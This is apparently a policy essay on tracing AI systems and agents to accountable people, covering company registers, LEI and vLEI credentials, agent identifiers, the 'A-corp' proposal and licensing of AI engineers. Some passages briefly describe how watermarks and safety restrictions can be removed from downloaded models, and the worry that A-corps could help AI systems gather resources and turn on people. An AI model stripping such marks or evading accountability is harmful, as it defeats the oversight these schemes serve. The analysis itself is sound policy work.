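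Progress was slow at first. By the end of June 2026, 55% of directors, 50% of members of limited liability partnerships (LLPs) and 42% of PSCs had reported a verified identity, according to official data cited in Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026). According to ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* (2026), PSCs lagged partly because many are also directors and overlook the need to enter the code a second time. A freedom-of-information request by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption showed that Companies House had sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026. In May, 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default.

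The transition period ended on 17 November. The next day, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that around 90% of live companies had complied. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, gives the exact figures as 88.1% compliant and a further 11.4% on a route to compliance or enforcement. These figures date from 11 November, before the deadline, and Salvador still used them on 2 December. On a register of about 5.5 million companies, 11.4% is more than 600,000.

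The June figure of 55% and the November figure of 90% aren't directly comparable, because the first counts people and the second counts companies. The November figure also covers only the requirements tied to a company's annual confirmation statement. A PSC who isn't a director had a separate deadline, set by their month of birth, so a company may count as compliant while its main owner remains unverified.

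Punishments have been light so far. The first prosecutions by the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct, ended in September 2026 with three directors paying fines of £80, £166 and £307 plus costs, according to its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). One had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague keep acting as a director. The authorities could easily find these people. Fines of that size would hardly worry someone making money from an illegal AI service.

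Identity checks make it harder to invent a director, but criminals can pay a real person to be one. Tax Policy Associates, a British non-profit, calls such people "muppets" and says that fraudsters often recruit them through Facebook. In March 2026 Companies House discovered that people in one community in Northern Ireland had sold their personal details over social media to criminals, who used them to set up fraudulent companies. It then flagged every application from the area for extra checks. It could do this because the cases were clustered in one place. Recruits scattered across the country would be much harder to spot.

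Formation firms can also fail to make proper checks. The High Court wound up three connected companies that had been registering British companies for overseas clients, and investigators found that more than 11,000 companies had gone onto the register without proper checks. Many had no real presence in the UK. This matters for the new system because authorised firms had carried out about a fifth of all identity verifications by March 2026.

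Companies House has yet to extend the scheme to limited partnerships, to companies that act as directors of other companies, or to the officers of companies that hold significant control. A verified director may also live abroad. A British regulator can learn the name of an AI operator in another country from a passport check, but still needs that country's help to question them. In 2025 Tax Policy Associates counted 900,000 British companies whose directors all lived abroad, and found them 17 times more likely to show signs of fraud than companies with at least one director in the UK.

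The register had a more basic weakness during the same period. In March 2026, Neidle revealed in *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (2026) that a logged-in user could open another company's private page by asking to file for it and then pressing the back key a few times when the site requested a code. The page showed directors' home addresses and full dates of birth. Companies House (2026) confirmed that the flaw dated from an October 2025 update and that users might have been able to file accounts or change directors without permission. It had no reports of misuse at that stage, and said that nobody had accessed passport data or altered documents already on file.

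For five months, someone could have verified their own identity honestly and still tampered with a stranger's company. Neidle points out that the confirmation email went to whoever made the change, so the victim would have had no warning. The register can reliably tie an AI service to a company only if the directors are real and the company controls its own entry.

### Ownership registers in the European Union

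EU countries began opening their registers of beneficial owners to the public under a 2018 directive that required it. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case about Luxembourg's register, ruling that it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed public access within days. A 2024 directive gives access to people who can show a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to put these access rules into national law.

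Tax and anti-money-laundering authorities kept their access throughout, so the information still exists, which is no longer true for most American companies. But the directive targets financial crime. It is unclear whether an official enforcing the AI Act would qualify for access, and a customer who wants to know who owns an obscure model provider probably would not.

### Well-known laboratories and obscure firms

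A plaintiff suing even a famous laboratory needs the exact legal name of the company responsible, because a technology group may contain dozens of companies and only one of them signed the contract. The register lists that name and the agent who accepts legal papers for the company, and a competent lawyer could find both within an hour. Banks similarly use legal entity identifiers, codes that tell companies apart, to pick out the right subsidiary.

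Who controls a large laboratory is harder to establish, and Delaware's certificate isn't much help. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of the company that runs the business. Anthropic set up a trust with the power to elect a majority of its directors. Neither power depends on how many shares the holder has, so a list of large shareholders, such as the one New York will collect under the RAISE Act, could miss the holder. The British definition of significant control suits these laboratories better because it covers the power to appoint directors.

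Investigators looking into an obscure firm must first find out who is behind it. To find the owner of the voice-cloning LLC, they would go from its certificate to the registered agent, then to whoever pays the agent's fee, and perhaps to a bank, with a legal demand at each step. If the firm were British, they would start with a named director whose identity had been checked. That director might be a front, but could still be questioned and prosecuted, and might know who recruited them. Having a verified person to start from seems to me the most useful thing a company register offers for AI accountability.

 

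The advantage exists only if the firm chooses to register in Britain. Someone can serve British customers through a Wyoming company, and AI chip smugglers use front companies that they can register wherever they choose.

Governments could make registers more useful by, for example, allowing access to AI models above a certain scale to be sold only by companies whose directors and owners have verified their identities. Britain already has a verification system, and its public register shows each director's status, so a cloud provider or an app store could check it before accepting a business customer. In the United States, the Treasury could in principle withdraw its exemption only for a narrow class of companies, such as those selling access to AI models, and keep it for other small businesses. The burden on honest start-ups would probably be small. Verification through the British government's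 login is free, and in a February 2026 survey for Companies House, 90% of the people who had done it found it easy.

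## Can an AI system or agent be tied to a registered company?

Britain's company register has millions of entries, and someone cheated by an AI agent has to know which one to look up. The agent may name a company, but anyone can program an agent to give any name. The register is useful only if the agent carries an identifier that belongs to exactly one company and that an impostor can't copy.

### The legal entity identifier

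When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out who had dealt with which of its many subsidiaries. That experience led to the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that belongs to one legal entity for life. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit, runs the LEI system. According to GLEIF's *Organizational Identity* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the main financial regulators, founded GLEIF, and a committee of 71 regulators oversees it. GLEIF accredits other organisations, including Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange, to issue the codes.

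A company applies to one of these issuers and supplies its official name and registered address, which the issuer compares with an authoritative public source, usually a company register. Issuers had fully confirmed 87.9% of records against public sources in mid-2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). In other cases the issuer has to rely on what the entity says about itself, often because it is a fund or trust that doesn't have to register anywhere. Issuers can also rely on checks by other organisations. *GLEIF appoints eMudhra Validation Agent to strengthen corporate identity trust* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that eMudhra, a digital-signature company, will use its own customer checks to help organisations get LEIs. This saves applicants from proving the same facts twice, but a mistake in eMudhra's checks could pass into the LEI record.

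Issuers also ask about parent companies, and 89% of entities report that they have no direct parent. A parent is defined as a company whose accounts include the entity's, so a firm owned by an individual can truthfully answer "none". The voice-cloning LLC with an owner in Lisbon could therefore have a complete and accurate LEI record that doesn't include the owner.

GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) counts 3.16 million active entities with a code in August 2026. About 1.2 million codes, equal to 38% of that number, had lapsed because the holder missed the yearly renewal, when an issuer rechecks the data. In WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs*, Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, said a lapsed code is still valid. The code still identifies the same company, but the address may be years out of date. The GLEIF report gives the system an average score of 99.99, so a near-perfect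 score evidently doesn't require records to have been checked recently.

Whether companies renew their LEI codes depends heavily on whether anyone requires it. LEI Worldwide, a firm that sells the codes, calculated from April 2026 figures that 60% of American codes and 55% of British ones had lapsed, but only 15% of Indian ones. India's central bank ties the code to companies' banking obligations. In China, where many of the leading open-weight models come from, 97.8% of holders failed to renew.

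Most companies never get a code, because they need one mainly to trade securities and derivatives. The United States has about 335,000 codes, roughly one for every hundred companies that the Corporate Transparency Act originally covered. A start-up that rents out AI agents can operate without one.

### From a code to a signature

LEIs are public, so a fraudster can paste a respectable company's code into an email. To prevent this, GLEIF developed the verifiable LEI (vLEI), which adds digital signatures. The signer creates a signature with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since.

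Suppose a manufacturer wants an AI agent to order parts. GLEIF signs a credential for an approved issuer, such as TrustAsia (Asset Servicing Times, *GLEIF qualifies TrustAsia as vLEI Issuer*). The issuer checks the manufacturer's LEI and the people who represent it, then signs a credential for the company. With the company's authorisation, the issuer also signs a credential that identifies the purchasing director in that role. The company can sign credentials for less formal roles itself. The director then signs a mandate that lets the agent place orders of up to £10,000. A supplier that receives an order can check each signature back to GLEIF's public key and check that no credential in the chain has been revoked.

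| Who signs what | What the signature proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| GLEIF signs the issuer's credential | GLEIF approved this issuer | The issuer has since become careless |
| The issuer signs the company's credential | The issuer accepted these people as the company's representatives | The issuer accepted impostors |
| The issuer or company signs the director's credential | The director had this role when the credential was signed | The director has left and nobody revoked it |
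| The director signs the agent's mandate | Someone with the director's key authorised this agent, within these limits | A thief has the key |
| The agent signs the order | Someone with the agent's key sent this order | A thief has the key, or someone has tricked the agent |

None of these signatures shows that the company is honest or can pay.

A thief with the agent's key can spend up to the £10,000 limit on each order, and one with the director's key can also write a new mandate with a higher limit. The vLEI lets key holders prepare a replacement key in advance and use it to shut a thief out, but only once they notice the theft. Orders the thief signs before then will look genuine.

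A careless issuer can do more damage, because it can give any number of impostors genuine credentials. Websites prove their identity through a similar chain, which has failed in this way. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch firm that issued website certificates, and made false certificates for Google. Somebody used these to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the firm went bankrupt within weeks. Its customers had to replace their certificates quickly.

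The link to the agent is the least developed part of the chain. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes how GLEIF and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested credentials that confirm a company's identity and the authority of the person acting for it. For agents, there are mostly proposals. In August 2026, GLEIF (2026) published a discussion paper on "Agent Mandate Credentials", which would work much like the director's mandate. GLEIF acknowledges that Agent-Anchor, which attaches a company's credential to an automated agent, is a prototype. *AGTP-LEI* (2026) sets out how an agent could inherit its company's vLEI, but it is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit for discussion and which is not a standard.

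Kech (2026) argues in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, a post on GLEIF's blog, that the law already assigns responsibility for agents, but that there is no fast way to prove which organisation an agent belongs to. GLEIF has an interest in this argument because it runs the system that would supply the proof. The legal claim is fair for ordinary purchases, where a company is usually bound by what it authorised, but less convincing when an agent does something that nobody authorised.

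### Business wallets and American standards

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Business Wallet, software that a company would use to identify itself, sign and seal documents, and show official certificates. Companies could choose whether to use one, but public authorities would have to accept them. The European Parliament and national governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law. The wallet would have firmer legal backing in Europe than the vLEI, which already works across borders but which businesses can generally refuse. Like the vLEI, the wallet would mainly identify companies and the people who act for them, so a company would still have to connect its AI agents to it.

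Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) note in *Who Governs the Machine?* that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards institute, began a project in 2026 on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents. The centre published a concept paper in February and took comments until April, when Kurtz and Krawiecka described the standards as forthcoming. The project concentrates on agents inside an organisation's own systems, and the centre's guides are voluntary.

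That work could still help an outsider indirectly. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that AI agents, automated workflows and other machine accounts outnumber human accounts in companies by more than 80 to 1, and that most organisations can't say who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. A victim might trace an agent to the right company and find that it doesn't know which employee set the agent up.

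### Identifiers for individual agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. The identifier could lead to information about the instance's model, its safety certifications and whoever deployed it. Chan and colleagues compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also tells an investigator what is known about other 747s. A business could look up the information before dealing with an agent, and someone who wanted to stop a malfunctioning agent would know whom to call. Chan and colleagues think identifiers make most sense for systems that can have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people.

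A follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), treats identifiers as one part of a larger set of shared systems outside the agents themselves. These include ways to bind an agent to a person or company, certify its properties, report incidents and undo harmful actions. The vLEI could do the binding. An identifier could work like a car's number plate, letting the authorities find the user without revealing the user's name to everyone.

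Both proposals depend on the deployer's cooperation. A large AI company could attach identifiers to millions of sessions automatically, but someone who runs an agent on their own computer could attach a false one or none at all.

### Registering agents as companies

Arbel and colleagues would go further and make the agent part of a registered entity, which they call an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Identified humans would own it, but AI agents would run it, and it could own property, make contracts and be sued. When the owners set one up, they would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited tokens to other agents. One token might let an agent read network settings, and another might let an agent spend up to $100. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and public keys, so a bank could check an agent's authority in a fraction of a second.

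The law would treat an action as the A-corp's if it carried the right signature, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether copies of a model are one agent or several. An A-corp also couldn't argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority, as an ordinary company sometimes can about an employee.

A-corps are meant to deter agents from causing harm as well as connect them to owners. Arbel and colleagues imagine a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart, but not the employee, when an employee went on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart often couldn't have foreseen the attack, whereas the employee could have chosen not to kill anyone. They think owners of AI agents will often be in Wal-Mart's position. An A-corp would give the agents something to lose, because a court could take away the money and computing power they need to pursue their goals. Agents running an A-corp would then have a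 reason to share its keys only with agents that have similar goals. Those that chose badly would lose their assets and drop out of the market. This part of the argument is speculative, since it assumes that agents will plan far enough ahead to care about a fine, and that courts will act before a badly run A-corp has done serious harm.

Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to demand A-corp credentials even if no law requires them, but they give four reasons this won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to ask for credentials. Some agents will present false ones. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer anonymous agents. Others will avoid checking because it costs money and because they can't be blamed for what they didn't know.

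They therefore want the law to require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and businesses to check their credentials. A business that didn't check could share liability for the harm. The law could begin with high-risk fields such as finance and health care. Investigators could find out who owned the A-corp, but a seller normally wouldn't, much as a shop accepts a payment card without knowing much about the cardholder.

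The pedestrian still can't use this scheme to identify who is responsible, because a car that hits someone doesn't present a signed token. A duty to register helps if the police can find the car and look up its A-corp, as they look up a car's owner from its number plate. It helps much less when an unregistered agent posts a deepfake online.

The most serious objection is that the limited liability Arbel and colleagues would give owners can weaken their financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss, and its owner has put $1,000 into the A-corp. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the owner's expected loss is only $20. A safeguard that cost $1,000 a year and removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but the owner would have no financial reason to buy it.

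Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when they have put too little money into a company or used it to hide fraud. Limited liability would not protect an owner who ordered the wrongdoing or carelessly built a harmful system. They also argue that limited liability would encourage people to register, and that punishing owners who couldn't have prevented the harm achieves little. They are willing to abandon limited liability if experience shows they were wrong. But a victim would still have to win a second argument in court to reach the owner's own money. Strangers, unlike customers, can't protect themselves by refusing to deal with an A-corp that has few assets, so compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital seems a better answer for them.

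Arbel and colleagues also consider whether they are treating software too much like a person, and whether A-corps would help AI systems gather resources and later turn on people. They answer that their proposal only requires agents to respond to incentives, whether or not the agents feel anything, and that courts can see and seize a registered entity's assets more easily than hidden ones. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly to criminals and could move to the least strict jurisdiction. The reply is that governments can require registration wherever an agent wants access to their markets or to computing power.

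The registry would need better checks than American company registers provide. Arbel and colleagues suggest extending the existing state registries and requiring disclosure of owners, but an investigator could not trace an A-corp to its real owner if the disclosed one were invented.

### Tracing a fraudulent order

Suppose an electronics wholesaler in Leeds gets an emailed order for 40 laptops, worth £38,000, on 30 days' credit. The sender is an AI agent that claims to be buying for Marlow Fittings Ltd, a building-supplies firm, and asks for delivery to a storage unit. The wholesaler sends the laptops and nobody pays. Marlow Fittings is a real company, but it knows nothing about the order.

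Without a credential, the wholesaler starts at Companies House and finds Marlow Fittings, the wrong company. The email came from a domain registered two weeks earlier, perhaps under a false name. Technical data in the message may point to a rented server, and an English court can order the hosting company to disclose its customer, but the application could cost much of what the laptops were worth. If the server is abroad, the wholesaler may have to go to a foreign court. If the agent used a model that an AI company hosts, that company may have an account name and payment details, but the wholesaler doesn't know which AI company to ask. The best lead is probably the storage unit, because somebody rented it and somebody collected the laptops, but an order for software licences wouldn't have involved a storage unit.

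Suppose the wholesaler gives credit only to agents with a mandate that leads back to a vLEI. The fraudster can't produce one for Marlow Fittings, so the wholesaler's system rejects the order and there is no fraud to trace. Preventing fraud like this is probably the main benefit of credentials.

The fraudster could also set up a company, get it a vLEI and order in its name. The wholesaler could then trace the signatures to an LEI, a register entry and a director with a verified identity, probably within an afternoon. By then the company might have no money, and the director might be someone paid to lend their name.

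If the fraudster has stolen a key from Marlow Fittings' purchasing director, every signature will be valid and will lead to an innocent company. In its investigation, Marlow Fittings could use the signed records to find out which key approved the agent and when. But it would have to persuade a court that a thief had used the key, and by the logic of the A-corp proposal it would have to pay even if it succeeded. The credential would help the wholesaler, largely at Marlow Fittings' expense.

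### Copied and locally run models

The wholesaler can rarely identify the agent from its messages alone, because the text doesn't contain a reliable sign of which model wrote it or who was running the model. A model's output about its own identity is also poor evidence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, the model sometimes identified itself to users as ChatGPT. An operator can also instruct a model to use any name.

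Copies of a downloaded model are identical files of numbers. The model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer has no log of what it wrote or for whom. Whoever runs it can also change it. Arbel and colleagues point to a version of an open-weight OpenAI model from which other people have removed most of the safety restrictions. Someone could remove an identifier stored with the model just as easily.

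Developers can try to mark a model's output. Google's SynthID, for instance, slightly shifts the model's choice of words in a pattern that software can detect later. The program that runs the model makes this shift, so someone who downloads the model and runs it themselves can turn it off. The public code for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, added an invisible watermark that users could remove by deleting one line. Researchers have also trained watermarks into the model itself. These are harder to remove, but further training can weaken them and rewriting the text can hide them.

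Companies can sign what their systems produce, and TrustAsia plans to explore combining the vLEI with Content Credentials, a standard for recording where a file came from. A valid signature is good evidence that a file came from the company named, but a missing one means little, because most files were never signed and anyone can strip a signature out. A watermark that survived copying and retraining would still identify only the model, not its operator. If a watermark showed that the laptop order came from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, Alibaba would have no record of who was running that copy.

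## Could professional licences make individuals answerable?

An investigator can use a company register, or any credential built on one, to trace a company, but a professional licence identifies a particular person, who can lose the right to practise. Doctors and engineers have answered for their decisions through licensing for more than a century, but nobody in the United States or the European Union needs a licence to build an AI model.

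### What a licence consists of

A structural engineer in the United States usually passes two national exams, with several years of supervised work in between. State law then reserves certain acts for licensed engineers, such as sealing the plans of a public building. The engineer must follow a code of conduct, and a state board can investigate complaints and suspend or revoke the licence. Clients, and sometimes strangers, can also sue for malpractice.

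A licensing board's power depends on a law that bars unlicensed people from practising. The ACM and the IEEE, the main associations for computing and electrical engineering, can expel members who break their codes of ethics. But as *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) points out, expelled members can still practise, because the work doesn't require membership.

Each part of a licence runs into a different difficulty with AI.

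| Part of a licence | Difficulty with AI work |
|---|---|
| Entry exam | Few AI degrees require courses in safety, so examiners have little shared syllabus to test |
| Legal monopoly | The law would have to say whether collecting data, testing a model or modifying a downloaded one counts as practice |
| Code of conduct | Codes exist, but they are vague and nobody has to follow them |
| Disciplinary board | Many of the experts who could judge a case work for the few companies that would supply the cases |
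| Malpractice liability | Courts would measure an engineer against the field's current habits |

Malpractice liability could make it harder to win a case against a careless engineer. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) explains that American courts have rejected claims of computer malpractice because programmers have no licence or enforceable code. If a victim can sue for ordinary negligence instead, the jury may decide that a whole industry's habits are careless, whereas in a malpractice case the court normally has to accept the profession's own custom as the standard. If every large laboratory skipped an expensive safety test, a licensed engineer who skipped it too would have a good defence to a malpractice claim.

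Sharma counts this deference as a benefit because it protects careful engineers from juries that don't understand the work. She also notes that courts stopped deferring to doctors when the public lost trust in them. But customary practice in a young field may be poor for years, and until it improves, victims would be better off under ordinary negligence rules.

### Sharma's case for licensing AI engineers

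Sharma wants a federal board to license anyone who builds commercial AI products. The board, which would include engineers and members of the public, would define the profession, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline people who broke them. A policy adviser mentioned Sharma's paper at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

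Sharma argues that much of the harm from AI comes from bad engineering. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become, and hospitals were using some of them within weeks. A review of 62 models that analysed chest scans found none fit for clinical use. Sharma thinks engineers who could lose their licences would have hesitated to sell such tools to hospitals. This is plausible for engineers who sell tools, but many of the models in the review came from academic research, which the licence she proposes would not cover.

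She then argues that nobody else is well placed to stop bad engineering. Companies profit from releasing products early, victims struggle to prove in court what went wrong, and regulators have too few experts. In 2011 about half as many new AI PhDs went into industry as into universities, but by 2021 more than twice as many did.

A licence could help an engineer refuse an order. A hospital can't make its doctors see twice as many patients if the care would become negligent, because each doctor can point to a duty that overrides the employer's instructions. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) similarly argues that a developer who refuses unethical work today can expect the employer to find somebody else to do it, but in a unified profession the replacement would be bound by the same code.

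Licensing works only if employers cannot use unlicensed staff instead. Doctors mostly have to practise where their patients are, but AI researchers don't have to work near their users. A laboratory could train a model in Toronto or Singapore with unlicensed staff and sell access to Americans over the internet. A national licence could prevent this only if the law also required a licensed engineer to approve whatever a company sells in the country, wherever its staff built it.

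The proposal also assumes the profession can agree on what safe practice is. Bryan Choi, another law professor, supports treating ordinary software developers as professionals but doubts the idea suits AI engineers, because the field is new and lacks agreed standards. Sharma replies that creating a profession would force the field to develop them. She would follow the example of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, for which thousands of experts reviewed research, tested draft criteria and took public comments over six years. ChatGPT is only four years old, so a board that took six years over its first manual would probably publish guidance on models that nobody used any more. A board would therefore have to start with narrow rules that it could revise quickly, such as how to document a test.

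Large teams also make it harder to hold one person responsible. On this problem, Sharma draws on the 1981 collapse of suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved a change that hung the lower walkway from the upper one, doubling the load on the upper walkway's connections. He argued that a colleague was responsible for that part of the structure. The American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise hold whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the safety tests.

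A seal would make it easier to find someone to question. But a short calculation would have exposed the mistake in Kansas City, and nobody can calculate from a model's design how it will respond to every request. An engineer who sealed a model would be vouching for behaviour that can be discovered only by testing, and testing would not reveal all of it.

Sharma exempts academic research and open-source work because the people doing it aren't selling a service to the public. But she also suggests that the profession might forbid the release of highly capable open models, in which case Meta could not make its engineers release one. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the board could forbid such a release only if releasing a model for anyone to download counted as professional practice, and then it would have to license many volunteers.

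### Does licensing raise quality or prices?

Any profession that controls entry can use that power to keep out competitors. Nearly a third of American workers need a licence, and cosmetologists train for about ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians, a gap that is hard to explain by the risk to customers. Practising doctors usually hold most of the seats on the boards that regulate them. Sharma reports that these boards have restricted entry and have been slow to discipline doctors, partly because they lack money.

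There is fairly clear evidence that stricter licensing goes with higher prices. A 2015 review by the Obama White House found higher prices in nine of 11 studies, and better quality in only two of 12. A later study of an online marketplace for home repairs and similar services found that stricter rules went with fewer competing bids and higher prices, but not with happier customers.

There are exceptions. When American states began licensing midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by roughly 7% compared with states that hadn't yet done so. Many midwives then had little training, so even a modest requirement could teach them useful skills, such as how to avoid infecting patients.

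Sharma argues that critics of licensing generalise from silly examples, and that even they accept it where customers can't judge quality for themselves. AI is such a case. Midwifery examiners knew what a safe delivery required, but it isn't clear that AI examiners know what safe AI requires. If they don't, licensing would mostly make engineers scarcer. Sharma hopes that portable licences would help engineers leave large companies and start their own. But a small firm would have to compete with those companies for a limited number of licensed people, and could afford fewer of them.

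As safeguards, she sensibly proposes filling half the board's seats with AI engineers who no longer practise, and possibly giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. Under that ruling, professionals who control a board can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises them.

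### The exam that hardly anyone took

In 1998 Texas became the first US state to license software engineers. The ACM opposed licensing, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable, according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022). Until 2006 applicants in Texas could qualify on experience alone. After that they had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering, because there was no exam for software engineering.

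Professional societies and the Texas board then worked on a national exam, and ten state licensing boards sent letters of support, as C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reported. The exam opened in 2013. NCEES, the council of state boards that ran it, counted 81 candidates over the first five annual sittings, or about 16 a year. The council reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 it decided to end this one after April 2019.

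NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that in April 2017, 15 people sat the software exam for the first time, while 317 sat the chemical engineering exam and 55 sat the one for naval architects. Tim Miller, who ran NCEES's exams, said that few software graduates were taking the preliminary exam and that it was hard to attract candidates if state boards weren't regulating the field. Passing the exam qualified a programmer for almost no work that an unlicensed colleague couldn't do.

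Engineers in other fields often don't need a licence either. Most states have some form of "industrial exemption" for engineers who work on their employer's own products or facilities, on the theory that the company will answer for the result. Structural engineers need licences mainly because they sell designs to the public. A similar exemption in an AI licensing law would cover nearly everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since they build their employers' products.

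The exemption has had serious consequences outside software. In September 2018, gas explosions and fires in Massachusetts killed one person and damaged more than 130 buildings. The utility, Columbia Gas, had replaced an old main without moving the lines that sensed its pressure. As pressure fell in the abandoned pipe, the control system kept sending more gas into the new one. State law had not required a licensed engineer to approve the plans. Federal investigators recommended ending the exemption for utilities, and by the end of the year Massachusetts required a licensed engineer's approval for gas projects.

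Newer AI credentials have the same weakness as the software exam, because the law doesn't reserve any work for the people who hold them. In 2025 ISACA, an association of information-system auditors, launched an AI audit certificate for people who already hold an auditing qualification. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has certified AI governance specialists since 2024. Employers may value both, but neither is legally required. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The oath would be voluntary, so an engineer who broke it could keep working.

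### Genuine licences from false diplomas

A licence is also only as reliable as the records behind it. HHS-OIG's *2023 Operation Nightingale Enforcement Action* (2023), from the inspector general of the US health department, describes a scheme that distributed more than 7,600 false nursing diplomas and transcripts from accredited schools in Florida. Buyers used them to enter the national nursing exam, and those who passed could get a genuine state licence, so a hospital that checked the licence number would have found nothing wrong.

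Many of them failed the exam. McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes, reported that buyers paid $15,000 on average and that about 2,400, roughly a third, passed. Some of the schools closed because of high failure rates. But candidates could improve their chances by choosing where to apply. Becker's Hospital Review's *3 nurse degree scheme updates* cites Iowa officials who said that students of these schools were encouraged to sit the exam in states with loose limits on retakes.

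The exam was a much weaker barrier in a later case. In June 2026 Carleen Noreus, the owner of two Florida schools, pleaded guilty after a two-week trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner of Two South Florida Nursing Schools Pleads Guilty* attributes 2,956 false diplomas to her schools and says that about 2,274 of the buyers, or 77%, passed the exam. They did so without having done the required clinical training.

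According to the Miami Herald's *Florida operator accused of selling fake degree to nurse*, one buyer took a few classes, passed the exam in 2021 and later worked at a hospital in Missouri. A prosecutor alleged that in 2023 she failed to respond properly as a patient deteriorated and died. The article also explains that a bad licence can be used well beyond Florida, because an agreement between states lets nurses licensed there work in 41 others.

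The investigation began with a tip from Maryland in 2019, not with a routine check by a licensing board. By September 2025 prosecutors had linked more than 20 schools to about 15,000 false diplomas. The cleanup has been slow because boards have to consider each nurse separately. Maryland's board let most of the nurses it reviewed keep their licences after they showed enough competence.

A board for AI engineers would face the same problem if it relied on degrees and employers' references. A written exam that candidates could sit at home would be worse, because by 2023 a language model could pass the multiple-choice questions of the American medical licensing exam. Examiners would need to watch candidates work, and boards would need to tell each other whom they had refused so that rejected applicants couldn't get a licence elsewhere.

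### Making one named person responsible

Licensing everyone who builds AI may be unnecessary if the law can make one person responsible for each release. The EU does this with medicines. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), a manufacturer must always have at least one "qualified person" available. The person needs a university education in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and normally at least two years of relevant experience. According to Pharmaceutical Technology (2010), the national authority must also register or approve them.

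Before a company can sell a batch, the qualified person must certify in a register that the company made and tested it according to the rules and the terms of its authorisation. Until then the batch stays at the factory or in quarantine. The record must remain available to inspectors for at least five years, so they can find out who approved a bad batch.

One person can't check everything, and the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) lets the qualified person delegate checks on 21 points, including supplier audits and staff training, as long as they have continuing assurance that the system is reliable. Several qualified persons can share responsibility for a batch if a formal document sets out who is responsible for what. The company keeps ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, so it can't escape liability by blaming the person who signed.

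The directive also gives the role some protection. The company must provide what the qualified person needs to do the job. It could still dismiss somebody for refusing to certify a batch, but it must tell the authority at once if it replaces the qualified person unexpectedly.

A qualified person inside the EU must also certify medicines made elsewhere, and laboratories in the EU must test each batch again unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country. The objection that research can move abroad is weaker against this kind of duty than against a licence for individual engineers, because the duty arises when the product enters the market.

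British financial regulation makes managers responsible instead of technical specialists. Since 2016 senior bank managers have needed regulators' approval before taking up their posts, and each has a written statement of the business areas they are responsible for. This means a bank's executives can't all say that a failed AI system belonged to another department. When the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine the manager if they show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime later spread to most other financial firms.

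A case about ordinary software shows how this works. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, in a migration run by a related company, Sabis. Many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. The bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had not made sure that TSB obtained enough assurance that Sabis was ready. In 2023, five years after the failure, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million. The regulator could fine Abarca because he was responsible for relying on someone else's work and hadn't checked it properly, without having to prove that he had written any faulty code.

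### What could someone sign before a model's release?

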